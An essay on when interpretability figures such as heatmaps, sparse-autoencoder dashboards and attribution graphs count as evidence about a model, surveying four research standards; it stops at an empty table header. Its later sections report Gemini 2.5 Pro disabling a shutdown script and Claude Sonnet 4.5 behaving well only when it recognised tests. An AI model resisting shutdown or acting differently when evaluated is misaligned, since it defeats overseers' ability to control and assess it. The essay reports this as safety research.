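# When an Interpretability Figure Counts as Evidence About a Model

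## What heatmaps, feature dashboards and attribution graphs show

A neural network's behaviour comes from a very large number of numerical weights set by a training procedure, not from rules written by a programmer. Its developers design the training procedure without specifying what the network will learn, and nobody can read the weights like source code. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to find out what such networks have learned and why they produce their outputs. Much of its evidence takes the form of pictures. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe that researchers often validate interpretability methods by whether the results look intuitively right, without rigorous testing. This raises the question of when a picture counts as evidence about a model.

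Three kinds of figure are widely used. A heatmap colours each pixel of an image, or each word of a text, by a score for its influence on the model's output. A feature dashboard is a page about one internal component of a model, showing the inputs on which it is most active. An attribution graph is a diagram for a single input, with boxes for internal components and arrows for their computed effects on one another. All three are drawn from arrays of numbers, so what a figure is evidence for depends first on what those numbers measure.

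### Heatmaps

Suppose an image classifier takes a photograph as inputs x₁, …, x_N, one per pixel, and gives it a score S(x) for the class "dog". The simplest heatmap colours pixel i by the gradient ∂S/∂xᵢ, the rate at which the score would change if only that pixel were altered very slightly. A common alternative multiplies the gradient by the input, giving xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual display, in which red marks inputs that push the output up and blue marks inputs that suppress it.

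A small linear model shows how far apart the two scores can be. Suppose the model rates a film review by counting three words:

rating = 4 × (count of "superb") + 1 × (count of "good") − 2 × (count of "dull")

One long review contains "superb" once, "good" eight times and "dull" three times, so its rating is 4 + 8 − 6 = 6. The last column of the table compares it with a typical review, which contains "good" five times, "dull" twice and no "superb".

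| Word | Count | Gradient | Gradient × input | Gradient × (count − typical count) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| good | 8 | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| dull | 3 | −2 | −6 | −2 |

Ordered by size, the gradient puts "superb" first, then "dull", then "good", and gradient times input gives the reverse order. Both columns are correct. The gradient helps in choosing one word to add to raise the rating, while the products explain how this review arrived at a 6, because in this model they add up to the rating. Ancona and colleagues give the example of an investor who holds $100,000 in an asset that grows by a factor of 1.05 and $1,000 in one that grows tenfold. The gradient is nearly ten times larger for the small holding, but the large holding accounts for $105,000 of the final $115,000.

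The last column of the table gives a third order: "superb", "good", "dull". Gradient times input has a built-in reference point, an input of all zeros, and a different reference point can change the ranking even if the model and the review stay the same. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, point out that the scores can be interpreted only if this reference is meaningful. For image classifiers they call zero a natural reference, because pixels near zero are often uninformative background. For other kinds of data, the scaling of the inputs matters. If the developers have rescaled the inputs to average zero, the formula measures departures from the average; otherwise, it may measure departures from a state that never occurs.

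The disagreement persists in nonlinear networks. Higgs and colleagues trained a small network to forecast the Lorenz system, the standard example of chaos. Its trajectories circle two lobes, and in the region between them a slight nudge determines which lobe a trajectory enters. The gradient scores of x and y peak in that region, but gradient times input gives them scores near zero around its centre, because the values of x and y there are close to zero. Over the whole sample, gradient scores had correlations of −0.08 to 0.02 with the family of scores that includes gradient times input. The correlation rose to as much as 0.35 when the researchers compared only magnitudes, so a map without signs makes the scores look more alike than they are.

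Other heatmap methods replace the gradient at a single point with a less local measure. Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a chosen baseline to the actual input. This helps where a network has saturated, meaning that an input matters a great deal but a tiny change to it no longer does. Occlusion covers part of the image and records how much the score changes. All of these methods still give one number per pixel, which cannot show how pixels act in combination. Ancona and colleagues proved that, for the methods they compared, the scores of every group of inputs add up to the effect of deleting that group only if the model behaves linearly.

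For text, the input at each position is a vector that represents the word, and gradient times input is the dot product of that vector with its gradient, which again gives one number per word. "Saliency map" originally meant the absolute value of the gradient, but *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) uses "saliency" only for gradient times input and integrated gradients, and calls the plain gradient "sensitivity". If a caption mentions only saliency, the reader can't tell which column of the table the figure shows.

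### Feature dashboards

Heatmaps cover only the input. To see inside a network, researchers record its activations, the lists of numbers that its layers compute between input and output. Each entry in a list is a neuron, the obvious unit to study, but many neurons respond to things that seem unrelated. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* revisits the best-known case, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

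The leading explanation has been superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. A feature here is a direction in activation space that stands for one concept. With more features than dimensions, the directions have to overlap, so reading one feature picks up some interference from the others. This does little harm as long as few features are active at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a formal definition, which requires that the directions overlap and that some decoder can still recover each feature's value to a stated accuracy.

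Researchers again disagree about how much this matters in practice. Cammarata argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for the image model with the cat-and-car neuron. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied what neurons in language models contribute to the output rather than what makes them fire. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Dashboards exist for neurons too, but most of those in the recent literature describe features from a sparse autoencoder.

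A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate, auxiliary network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features out of a large dictionary. It has two layers. In the version of Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, the encoder takes an activation vector x and computes for each feature i an activation

fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

where training has set the vector eᵢ and the number bᵢ. The decoder then tries to rebuild x by giving each feature a direction dᵢ and adding the directions up in proportion:

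x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_F d_F

Training minimises the squared difference between x and x̂ plus a penalty on the size of the feature activations. The penalty drives most fᵢ to zero on any given input, which is what "sparse" means. Templeton and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained three SAEs, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the middle layer of the company's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on any token (a word or piece of a word), and the reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations. Because the training objective includes only the reconstruction error and the sparsity penalty, it doesn't ensure that a feature is a concept the model itself uses.

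People use a dashboard to try to work out what one of these features represents. It mainly shows the text snippets that activate the feature most strongly, with each token shaded by activation. For a feature that the Anthropic team named "Golden Gate Bridge", nearly all of the strongest examples refer to the bridge. Many dashboards also show examples with weaker activation, which tend to be less closely related. The same feature responds weakly to other bridges, monuments and tourist attractions. Another panel lists the output tokens that the feature promotes. Researchers obtain this list by following the feature's direction straight to the model's output, so it shows only the feature's direct effect and not its effects through later layers.

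A language model now usually writes the label at the top of a feature dashboard. Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts dashboards, labels one feature in layer 17 of the open model Llama 3.1 8B "references to data display or visualization". GPT-4o mini wrote that label, and the examples on the page come from 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about 3.1 million tokens. According to Neuronpedia, one of its labelling methods gives the language model 24 tokens around each point of maximum activation and the ten output tokens that the feature promotes most. A label produced this way summarises the feature's strongest activations and can fit the weaker ones badly.

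### Attribution graphs

Unlike a dashboard, which describes one feature over many inputs, an attribution graph describes many features on one input. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) introduces the method with a small 18-layer language model and the name of an invented organisation. Given the text "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the model continues with "DAG". In the simplified graph, features for the words "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" have arrows to features that promote the letters D, A and G in the right positions, which in turn have arrows to a "say DAG" feature and to the output.

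The nodes of the full graph are the active features, the prompt tokens, the candidate outputs, and error terms for whatever the features don't reconstruct. Each arrow represents the direct effect of one node on another, computed as the source node's activation multiplied by a weight.

The features come from a transcoder, which uses sparse features to reproduce a layer's output from its input. An SAE instead rebuilds the activations at one place in a network. Ameisen and colleagues replaced the model's multilayer perceptrons, the blocks that transform the information at each token, with transcoder features. They kept the attention layers, which move information between tokens. The result is the replacement model, a more readable imitation of the original. On a test set of varied prompts, their largest replacement model for the 18-layer model predicted the same most likely next token as the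 original half the time.

To draw a graph for a particular prompt, the researchers add the reconstruction errors back in as constants and hold the attention patterns at the values the original model produced. The replacement model then matches the original exactly on that prompt. The researchers warn that an exact match does not guarantee a shared mechanism, and they compare the situation to a Taylor approximation, since a tangent agrees with a curve at one point but diverges from it farther away. Likewise, two systems can give identical outputs on a prompt but respond differently once someone changes an internal value.

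This kind of figure can be made without transcoders. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as SAE features. It traces circuits, the subsets of components that carry out a particular behaviour, directly among neurons. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a shift at Anthropic over the past year from decomposing whole models into components towards research with more immediate uses in safety, such as monitoring models for misaligned behaviour and tracing its causes.

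### Faithful and plausible explanations

All three figures can look convincing without being right about the model. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, set out the vocabulary that much of the field now uses. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. An explanation can have either property without the other, and they regard confusing the two as dangerous. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in that case.

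They also imagine a heatmap system for text that highlights random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users soon get better at telling good answers from bad ones, because the sensible-looking maps accompany the correct answers, but the highlights have nothing to do with how the model reached its answer. Better performance by users is therefore not evidence of faithfulness. On this view, neither is a human judge's opinion, since a person who understood the model well enough to judge the explanation would not need it.

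Researchers can test a heatmap as a claim about which inputs matter, for instance by deleting the highest-scoring inputs and seeing whether the output changes. Ancona and colleagues did this for a network that reads handwritten digits. On an image of a zero, integrated gradients gave high scores to the empty space in the middle, and occlusion of single pixels did not. The integrated-gradients map is more appealing because a person would also identify a zero by its empty middle. But when the researchers deleted pixels in order of score, the pixels that occlusion ranked highest had the larger effect at first, and those ranked by integrated gradients had the larger effect only after about 20 deletions. The test showed something the two pictures alone could not, which is that integrated gradients was better at identifying pixels that matter together but worse at identifying pixels that matter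 individually.

A faithful map can also look wrong. In the Lorenz experiment, Higgs and colleagues could compute from the equations which inputs ought to matter, and the network's scores could differ most from those values where its forecasts were best. A meteorologist who rejected such a map as physically absurd would be mistaking a property of the network for an error in the map.

Jacovi and Goldberg do not expect any explanation to be perfectly faithful, because an explanation simplifies and so loses information. They ask researchers to assess the degree to which a method is faithful for particular models, tasks and inputs.

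### Three claims that a figure may support

Suppose a dashboard shows a feature whose most strongly activating examples are all passages about lying. A researcher might use the dashboard to support any of three claims of quite different strength.

The weakest claim is that the feature is correlated with a concept, for example that it tends to be active when the text is about lying. Observation alone can establish this. Templeton and colleagues, who found such features in Claude 3 Sonnet, caution that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying are different. A feature that responds to the topic is compatible with any of them.

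A stronger claim is that changing the feature changes the output. Researchers cannot establish this by observation alone; they have to intervene by altering an internal value while the model runs and recording what happens. One such intervention is ablation, which means removing a component or setting it to a neutral value such as zero. Researchers may also amplify a feature or reverse its sign. Templeton and colleagues therefore treat "the concept is present when the feature is active" and "intervening on the feature produces relevant behaviour" as separate claims with separate evidence.

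The strongest claim is that the feature, with the connections in the figure, is the mechanism the model uses. Barez and colleagues stress that showing that an intervention alters a behaviour is much weaker than showing that one has identified the mechanism behind it. An experiment by Ameisen and colleagues illustrates the difference. Their attribution graph for the sum 36 + 59, which they computed for the larger model Claude 3.5 Haiku, contains one pathway for the final digit and others for the approximate size of the answer. When they reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6, the model answered 98 instead of 95, keeping the tens digit. When they reversed the features for a number ending in 9, it answered 91. Both results support the claim that these features influence the final digit. Only the first fits the more detailed explanation that the model adds the remaining digit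 to itself, since 9 + 9 ends in 8 but 6 + 6 ends in 2, which would give 92. The researchers advise treating such numerology with caution.

Shi and colleagues make finer distinctions, using six levels. At the lowest level, the activations contain information about a feature. The next three are reading the feature's value accurately, recovering its actual direction, and replacing the activations with a reconstruction that preserves the model's behaviour. The top two are intervening to change behaviour through the claimed pathway, and predicting the results of interventions that weren't used to fit the explanation. They do not present each level as implying the ones below it. For example, a reconstruction can preserve behaviour without reproducing the computation that generated it.

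A heatmap fits this scheme a little awkwardly. The gradient does measure cause and effect, because it gives the effect of a tiny change to an input pixel, but it doesn't show how the layers in between use that pixel.

### Choices made before anyone sees the figure

Researchers make several more decisions when they turn the computed numbers into a printed figure. Most are unavoidable, because an attribution graph for even a short prompt can have millions of arrows, too many for anyone to read. But each decision affects how clear and orderly the model appears.

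- Someone picks the example. Templeton and colleagues say openly that they selected their introductory features for having straightforward interpretations and that these do not represent the rest. Within each of those dashboards, the snippets come from the 20 texts that activate the feature most.
- The colour scale may discard information. A saliency map of absolute values gives evidence for a class and evidence against it the same colour. Higgs and colleagues found that adding up absolute scores over all outputs hid the fact that one input mattered largely through its effect on a single output.
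- A threshold determines how weak an activation may be and still appear. Rounding small activations to zero can make a feature look more specific, as the Anthropic team observed, and it does so by removing the examples that fit the label least. In an occlusion map the size of the covered patch has a comparable effect: in an example from Ancona and colleagues, the map centred on the main subject of the photograph only when the patches were large.
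- Pruning removes the nodes and arrows with the least influence on the output. With the default settings of Ameisen and colleagues it cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and loses 20% of the behaviour that the graph explained. Hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of arrows often remain, so the simple diagrams in their publication reflect a good deal of further selection.
- Grouping merges several features into one box. The researchers did this by hand, because no automatic method covered all the groupings they needed. Three features that respond to "digital" in different contexts became a single box, which is easy to defend for an acronym where only the initial D matters. A box in their graph for a prompt about the basketball player Michael Jordan is harder to take at face value, since it includes a feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan's name.
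- Labels come last and probably do the most to guide a reader. For their graphs Ameisen and colleagues wrote most labels themselves, having found human labels generally more reliable than automatic ones. They wrote them with the feature's examples, its promoted tokens and sometimes its neighbours in the graph in view, so a label that agrees with the arrows around it is not always independent support for them.

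## What four research communities require of a figure

Interpretability researchers disagree about what they need before believing a figure, beyond knowing how someone made it. Their answers fall roughly into four groups. Some examine the same component of a network in many different ways. Others accept a causal claim only after someone has changed the model and seen the predicted effect. Researchers who think statistically ask how often the same method would produce such a figure from a network with nothing to find. A fourth group asks what people can do with the figure.

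### How the communities came apart

The split is partly a historical accident, which Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) describe in *Mechanistic?*. Around 2020, machine learning mostly meant image classification, and interpretability mostly meant heatmaps. Researchers in natural language processing (NLP) occasionally used heatmaps but mainly studied what a network's internal activations encode. Their workshop, BlackboxNLP, began in 2018 and immediately became one of the most popular in the field.

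The NLP researchers learned caution from probing, in which they train a small classifier, called a probe, to read some property, such as a word's grammatical role, from a network's activations. Many probes succeeded, but without careful experimental design, many also seemed to extract more from random word vectors than from trained ones, and critics began to ask for baselines. A successful probe also shows only that the information is in the activations, and the network may never use it.

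Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 to distinguish the study of circuits from heatmaps, which were attracting growing criticism. The approach was new in computer vision, but when the circuits researchers turned to language models in 2021, they entered a field that already had similar goals and methods. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the newcomers differed from the existing NLP researchers mainly in culture. Many came from outside NLP, some from outside machine learning, and they had often joined because of arguments that language models posed an existential risk. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers or at invitation-only workshops. Some opposed publishing at all because they thought it would advance dangerous capabilities.

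Many NLP researchers didn't know this community existed. They complained when its papers began to appear at academic conferences that the newcomers were reinventing known tools. For example, a popular guide credited a 2022 paper with activation patching (copying an internal value from one run of a model into another), although two groups had already applied it to neural networks in 2020.

Saphra and Wiegreffe find that "mechanistic" now has four meanings. The strictest is research that identifies causal mechanisms inside a network, and a looser one is any research on a network's internals. The word can also mean work by members of the community that grew up around circuits research, or all interpretability research. A caption that calls a graph "mechanistic" may therefore mean that the graph shows a tested cause, or only that it came from a particular community. Many NLP researchers have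 since adopted the label, which attracts students and grants, but the standards of evidence have been slower to merge.

### Inspection

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, defend close looking by comparing it to early microscopy. Microscopes languished for about fifty years until Robert Hooke published drawings of what he had seen through one, including the first picture of a cell. The discovery of cells was a qualitative result that changed biology. Olah and colleagues propose to study a neural network as a biologist studies an organism, by making falsifiable claims about small parts of the network. They contrast this with the benchmarks they associate with deep learning and the user studies they associate with human-computer interaction, which they think tend to measure whether a method is useful rather than whether its findings are true.

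Olah and colleagues' main example is a family of neurons in an early layer of InceptionV1, an image classifier. The neurons appear to detect curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, with each neuron responding to a different orientation. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that the neurons do detect curves.

1. Feature visualisation. A computer adjusts an image to make one of the neurons fire, and curves reliably appear. Everything in the image is there because it made the neuron fire more, so the researchers count this as causal evidence.
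2. Dataset examples. The photographs that excite a neuron most strongly contain curves in the expected orientation. Photographs that excite it moderately tend to contain less perfect curves, or curves at a slightly different angle.
3. Synthetic examples. The researchers drew curves with different orientations, curvatures and backgrounds. The neurons fired only near the expected orientation, and they did not fire strongly for straight lines or sharp corners.
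4. Joint tuning. When the researchers rotated a photograph that excited one neuron, that neuron gradually stopped firing and the neuron for the next orientation started. Together the family covers the full circle.
5. Implementation. The weights leading into a neuron can be read as a procedure for finding curves. At every point along the arc, simpler curve detectors with a matching orientation excite the neuron and those with an opposing orientation inhibit it.
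6. Use. The later neurons that take input from the curve detectors respond to things that contain curves, such as circles, spirals and rounded surfaces.
7. Reimplementation. The researchers set all the weights by hand according to their account of the algorithm, and the handmade neurons behaved much like the originals.

The case is strong because these arguments could go wrong in different ways. Photographs of curves may contain something else that excites the neuron, which a plain drawing leaves out. The drawings cover only the alternatives that the researchers thought of, but image optimisation isn't limited to those. The weights provide evidence about how a neuron would respond to images that nobody has tried. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) later carried out the reimplementation in detail. They read the algorithm off the weights and rebuilt it as an artificial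 network.

Olah and colleagues don't claim to have ruled out every alternative. The neurons might also fire for some rare stimulus that is not a curve, and many of the smaller weights remain unexplained. They believe the evidence meets the standard of neuroscience, from which they took several of their methods. They can answer the suspicion that researchers only find what they expect by pointing to another family of neurons in the same network. These fire when one side of a region has fine detail and the other is smooth, as happens where an object stands in front of a blurred background. Nobody on the team had predicted these neurons, and they were confusing at first.

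The standard is harder to apply to more abstract concepts. For a neuron that seems to detect dogs' heads from any angle, *Zoom In* relies mostly on feature visualisation and dataset examples, which its authors consider quite a strong argument. They suggest also testing the neuron on dog heads rendered from a 3D model. They concede that some of the seven methods take a lot of effort at this level, but expect the arguments from weights to remain easy to apply. A follow-up article, *Curve Detectors*, says they thought the effort worthwhile because, if every neuron were meaningful and the connections formed meaningful circuits, researchers might eventually reverse-engineer whole networks.

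Some of the same people now work at Anthropic, where the approach continues. Ameisen and colleagues write that "Interpretability is ultimately a qualitative property" of the features in their attribution graphs, best judged by seeing the features in action. They therefore published thousands of feature dashboards, including 50 features drawn at random for each of the two models they studied, which helps readers guard against cherry-picking. They also leave it to readers to check whether the features grouped in each box belong together. Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to human judgements of faithfulness doesn't quite apply, because Ameisen and colleagues are asking whether people can understand a feature. They test separately whether the model uses the mechanism in the graph.

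Anthropic also publishes early results and labels them as such. In the June 2026 issue of *Circuits Updates*, it asks readers to treat the contents like a colleague's preliminary remarks at a lab meeting. One experiment uses a sparse autoencoder trained on activations averaged over a whole conversation turn instead of on those of single tokens. The first example is a conversation in which a model wrongly gives 95 as the highest number below 100 that contains no 9. The ordinary autoencoder's strongest features are about numerical reasoning, while the new one's strongest feature is about wrong answers to number puzzles.

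That example makes the new method look clearly better. The researchers then compared the two methods using a language model as judge, with mixed results. The judge preferred the new method's description of a turn 77% of the time, but it picked the right turn out of ten 74% of the time using the new features and 95% of the time using the old ones. A slide with only the opening example would omit both the comparison and the notice about lab meetings.

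### Intervention

A language model might refuse a request because it represents the request as toxic, or because the request mentions a demographic group that often comes up in toxic text. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) give this example in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, a survey of causal interpretability. A model that responds to toxicity itself is much more likely to behave well on new requests. A dashboard may not distinguish the two cases, since a feature for either property could be active on many of the same texts.

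Researchers in this tradition settle it by changing something inside the model. Let x be the request, z an internal component, and m a measure of the output, such as the probability of a refusal. The researchers first run the model normally, so that z takes its natural value z₁. They then run it on the same request with z forced to another value z₂. The difference is the indirect effect of the component:

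IE = m(x | z = z₁) − m(x | do(z = z₂))

The word "do" means that the experimenter set the value. If the probability of refusal falls from 0.9 to 0.2, the indirect effect is 0.7. As part of the experiment, the experimenter chooses the replacement value, which may be zero, an average over many inputs, or the value from an input with the opposite answer.

By this standard, a picture is a source of hypotheses. Mueller and colleagues describe the visualisations of the 2000s as valuable for that purpose, though generally not causal. They also classify sparse autoencoders as correlational, because training one doesn't require intervening on the model. The features may still turn out to be causes.

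Researchers can learn from an indirect effect that a component matters, but not what it contributes. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) address the second question in *Causal Abstraction*. They note that, in one sense, researchers already know every causal fact about a network, because they have all its weights and can calculate what any change would do. But researchers still lack a simpler description that a person can understand, and assurance that it isn't a "just-so" story with no connection to what happens in the network. Under the theory of causal abstraction, for a simple algorithm to count as a faithful simplification, changing a variable in the algorithm and making the corresponding change in the network must lead to the same output.

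The standard experiment is an interchange intervention, a form of activation patching that tests a specific prediction. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and a figure suggests that it first adds two of them and stores the subtotal in a certain group of neurons. The researchers run the network on 1 + 2 + 3 and on 4 + 5 + 6. They then run 1 + 2 + 3 again, but replace the activations of those neurons with the ones from 4 + 5 + 6.

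| If the neurons hold | The network should answer |
|---|---|
| the subtotal of the first two numbers | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| only the first number | 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 |
| the final total | 15 |
| nothing that the network uses | 6 |

Each hypothesis predicts a different answer after the swap, so the swap can refute the figure's account even when the neurons clearly matter. Setting the neurons to zero might only have shown that the answer gets worse. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for methods in mechanistic interpretability, calls a match between the algorithm and the network "a piece of evidence in favor of the hypothesis". The overall score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the proportion of cases that match. A similar count for the sign reversals in Ameisen and colleagues' addition graph would give the detailed account one correct prediction out of two.

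Geiger and colleagues think the field can be this strict because researchers can measure and change every value in a neural network exactly. In their view, claims about a network's structure can therefore meet the highest standard of experimental falsification. People who study weather, brains or economies often have to draw conclusions from observation because they can't alter the system as they please.

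Some would go further and reserve the word "mechanism" for a complete causal chain from input to output. Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that this would exclude most early work in mechanistic interpretability. Even the well-known discovery of induction heads, components that help a model continue a repeated pattern such as ABABA by finding what followed the previous A, would not qualify, because it explains one link in the chain but not how the model detects the repetition.

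### Statistical inference

In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. A scan consists of many small volumes, and some will match by chance unless researchers correct for the number of comparisons. The study contributed to a wider reexamination of statistical practice in neuroscience.

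Méloux and colleagues argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025, since revised) that interpretability needs a similar reckoning. Its methods, including some causal ones, have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They propose treating an explanation as an estimate. A pollster who surveys a thousand people reports a margin of error because another thousand would have answered a little differently. A circuit diagram also depends on a limited sample of inputs and on the settings of the method that found it, but most diagrams come with no margin of error.

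In their framework, researchers have to settle three things before they can say how good an explanation is: which questions it should answer, what form it may take, and how to score a wrong answer. The error of an explanation e is then

L(e) = the average, over questions q, of D(true answer to q, answer to q according to e)

where D is the penalty for a wrong answer. Interchange intervention accuracy fits this scheme exactly. The questions are interchange interventions, each with equal weight, and the penalty is 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one, so the accuracy equals 1 − L. Méloux and colleagues accept it as a measure, but object that researchers usually report it as a bare number. If a hypothesis predicts 83 out of 100 randomly chosen swaps correctly, for instance, the accuracy over all possible swaps could plausibly lie anywhere from about 75% to 90%. And that range leaves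 out any variation from the search that located the neurons in the first place, which often has a random element.

A claim needs three kinds of support to meet their standard. The first is a comparison with a null model, a system that lacks the mechanism in question. This is usually the same architecture with random weights, but researchers can also reset a single block of the network, shuffle the labels in the data or use a checkpoint from early in training. Each comparison rules out a different alternative explanation. The second is a report of how much the result varies with the inputs, random seeds and settings. The third is an argument that the explanation is identifiable, meaning that no incompatible explanation fits the evidence equally well. If several explanations fit equally well, researchers should report all of them.

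This need not take much work. Some null models require no retraining and at most one run of the network. If a result beats all B null systems it is compared with, the p-value is 1/(B + 1), so 20 systems are enough to get just below the conventional threshold of 0.05. Méloux and colleagues also do not expect every paper to include the formalism, though its authors should be able to state their choices if asked.

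They don't believe that a network has one correct explanation, because people have different purposes. But once researchers have fixed the questions and the scoring, which explanation answers best is objective. As the paper concedes, researchers can abuse this by choosing questions that favour a preferred explanation. The only rule is that they must declare the choice, so that readers can recognise it as an assumption. For people who do think that a network implements one true algorithm, Méloux and colleagues argue instead that finding it requires evidence that singles it out.

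The framework exempts exploratory work, which aims to produce hypotheses rather than test them. It also exempts studies of what people understand from an explanation, and systems that can't be represented as a causal model with a fixed distribution of inputs. The exemption for exploratory work covers many dashboards and graphs, including those that Anthropic publishes as lab-meeting remarks. But a dashboard loses that exemption, and needs a null model and a statement of uncertainty, once a paper uses it to support a claim about how a model computes something.

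The statistical and interventional standards are compatible, and some researchers are beginning to combine them. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026), who works in biostatistics, proposes a way to evaluate causal claims about networks. The evaluation is "anytime-valid", meaning its guarantees hold no matter when the experimenter stops collecting data.

### Use

Researchers in human-computer interaction and explainable AI have long worried that a figure might pass all of these tests and still help nobody. *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) follows earlier position papers, including one by Doshi-Velez and Kim from 2017, on what explanations ought to achieve. Moshkovitz and colleagues hold that an explanation has value only if its intended users can understand it and act on it. They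 give the example of a method that successfully visualises a model's internal representations but doesn't help anyone make a decision. A developer looking for a bug and an auditor checking a system need different things, so researchers can't judge an explanation without saying who will use it and why.

They say that a useful explanation must, in most cases, also be faithful to the model. But a faithful explanation can be too coarse to help, and only a study with users can reveal that. Of the 617 recent machine learning papers they surveyed, 11% included such a study. They direct this criticism at methods that promise to help someone, and exempt research on model internals that aims at scientific understanding.

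Measuring whether people debug, audit or decide better with an explanation than without it would give better evidence than asking whether they find it helpful. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that practitioners can be enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstand. In their survey of 34 researchers and practitioners who had used explanation methods, 26 had found the methods at least moderately helpful, but 15 said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality, and 8 had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it.

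Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team applies a different test of usefulness. Neel Nanda, a member of the team and one of the field's founding figures, told Robert Wiblin in a 2025 interview that the field's most ambitious vision was probably dead. That December, the team's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) announced a move away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. The team now measures progress with proxy tasks, which are objective tests on today's models that stand in for a goal the researchers care about, such as detecting a model that deceives its developers.

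The team came to this view partly through its work on sparse autoencoders. It spent much of 2024 trying to reduce their reconstruction error for a given level of sparsity, but nobody could say how small the error had to be before the features were good enough. Proxy tasks were more informative. For example, the researchers had predicted that a classifier built from a few autoencoder features would handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary classifier, and this turned out to be largely false. They concluded that autoencoders are good for finding things nobody was looking for, but that building a dataset is usually a better way to answer a specific question.

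They also insist on trying simple methods first. In one experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro was given a series of maths problems and warned that the computer would shut down before it finished. The model sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. To find out why, the team read the model's written reasoning rather than building an attribution graph. The reasoning suggested that conflicting instructions had confused the model. When the team added to the prompt that the shutdown took priority over everything else, the model always complied. Another group later found that some coding models still occasionally resisted when given the same instruction, so the explanation may not hold for every model.

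The DeepMind team accepts that a proxy can lose its meaning when researchers optimise for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. A lie detector that only catches explicit admissions such as "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a benchmark and miss every case of strategic deception. The team recommends that researchers keep comparing the proxy with the real goal and replace it when the two diverge. It adds that a proxy task can test understanding directly. In one published experiment, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and challenged colleagues, who didn't know the goal, to find it. A simpler test is to predict the effect of an intervention and then check the prediction.

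The hidden-goal experiment illustrates both the reply and the problem. As the DeepMind team acknowledges, the investigators had access to training data with some obviously suspicious documents, so some solutions came close to searching the documents for the answer. Those solutions would be a poor guide to finding a hidden goal in a model whose training data contained no such clues.

A forum post called *The pragmatic interpretability trap* argues more pointedly that the pragmatic approach makes methods that use a model's internals compete with methods that don't and that need far fewer resources. The work that survives is whatever scored well, whether or not it produced any understanding, and the post predicts that the measure of performance will "eat" the measure of understanding. Checking a proxy regularly doesn't answer this criticism, because a sound proxy could still favour the method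 that needs fewer resources. Tests that require a prediction about the model's internals are a better answer, since prompting alone can't supply one.

The team partly concedes that the biggest scientific advances may come from curiosity that no one could have justified in advance. Its members disagree about how much of the field should work that way, and argue only that such work is now over-represented. They suggest that researchers who explore freely should stop after a set time, often two weeks, and try to show that what they found changes the result of some test.

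### What the standards have in common

None of the four groups treats a figure alone as proof of a mechanism. Even Ameisen and colleagues, whose community has the most reason to value inspection, describe their attribution graphs as sources of hypotheses, which researchers must then test by perturbing the original model. *Zoom In* had already proposed that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. The exemption for exploratory work in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* and the time limit at DeepMind both allow researchers to inspect a model before they test their hypotheses.

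The groups still differ over how much testing is enough, as one of the DeepMind team's favourite examples shows. When Anthropic ran its existing alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour unexpectedly fell to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Anthropic's researchers found a direction in the model's activations associated with recognising a test, subtracted it, and saw misaligned behaviour in about 8% of cases.

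For the DeepMind team this was a success, because a safety test had stopped working and interpretability researchers repaired it. Someone applying the interventional standard would want to know whether the direction represents only the recognition of tests. The team says the direction might also carry concepts related to misalignment, in which case subtracting it could have caused the bad behaviour instead of revealing it, but the team doubts that this happened. The statistical standard would call for subtracting other directions of the same size to see how often that also produces misaligned behaviour. A researcher in the inspection tradition would start by reading the texts on which the direction is most active.

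| Position | What counts as evidence | What a figure alone is worth | The error it fears most |
|---|---|---|---|
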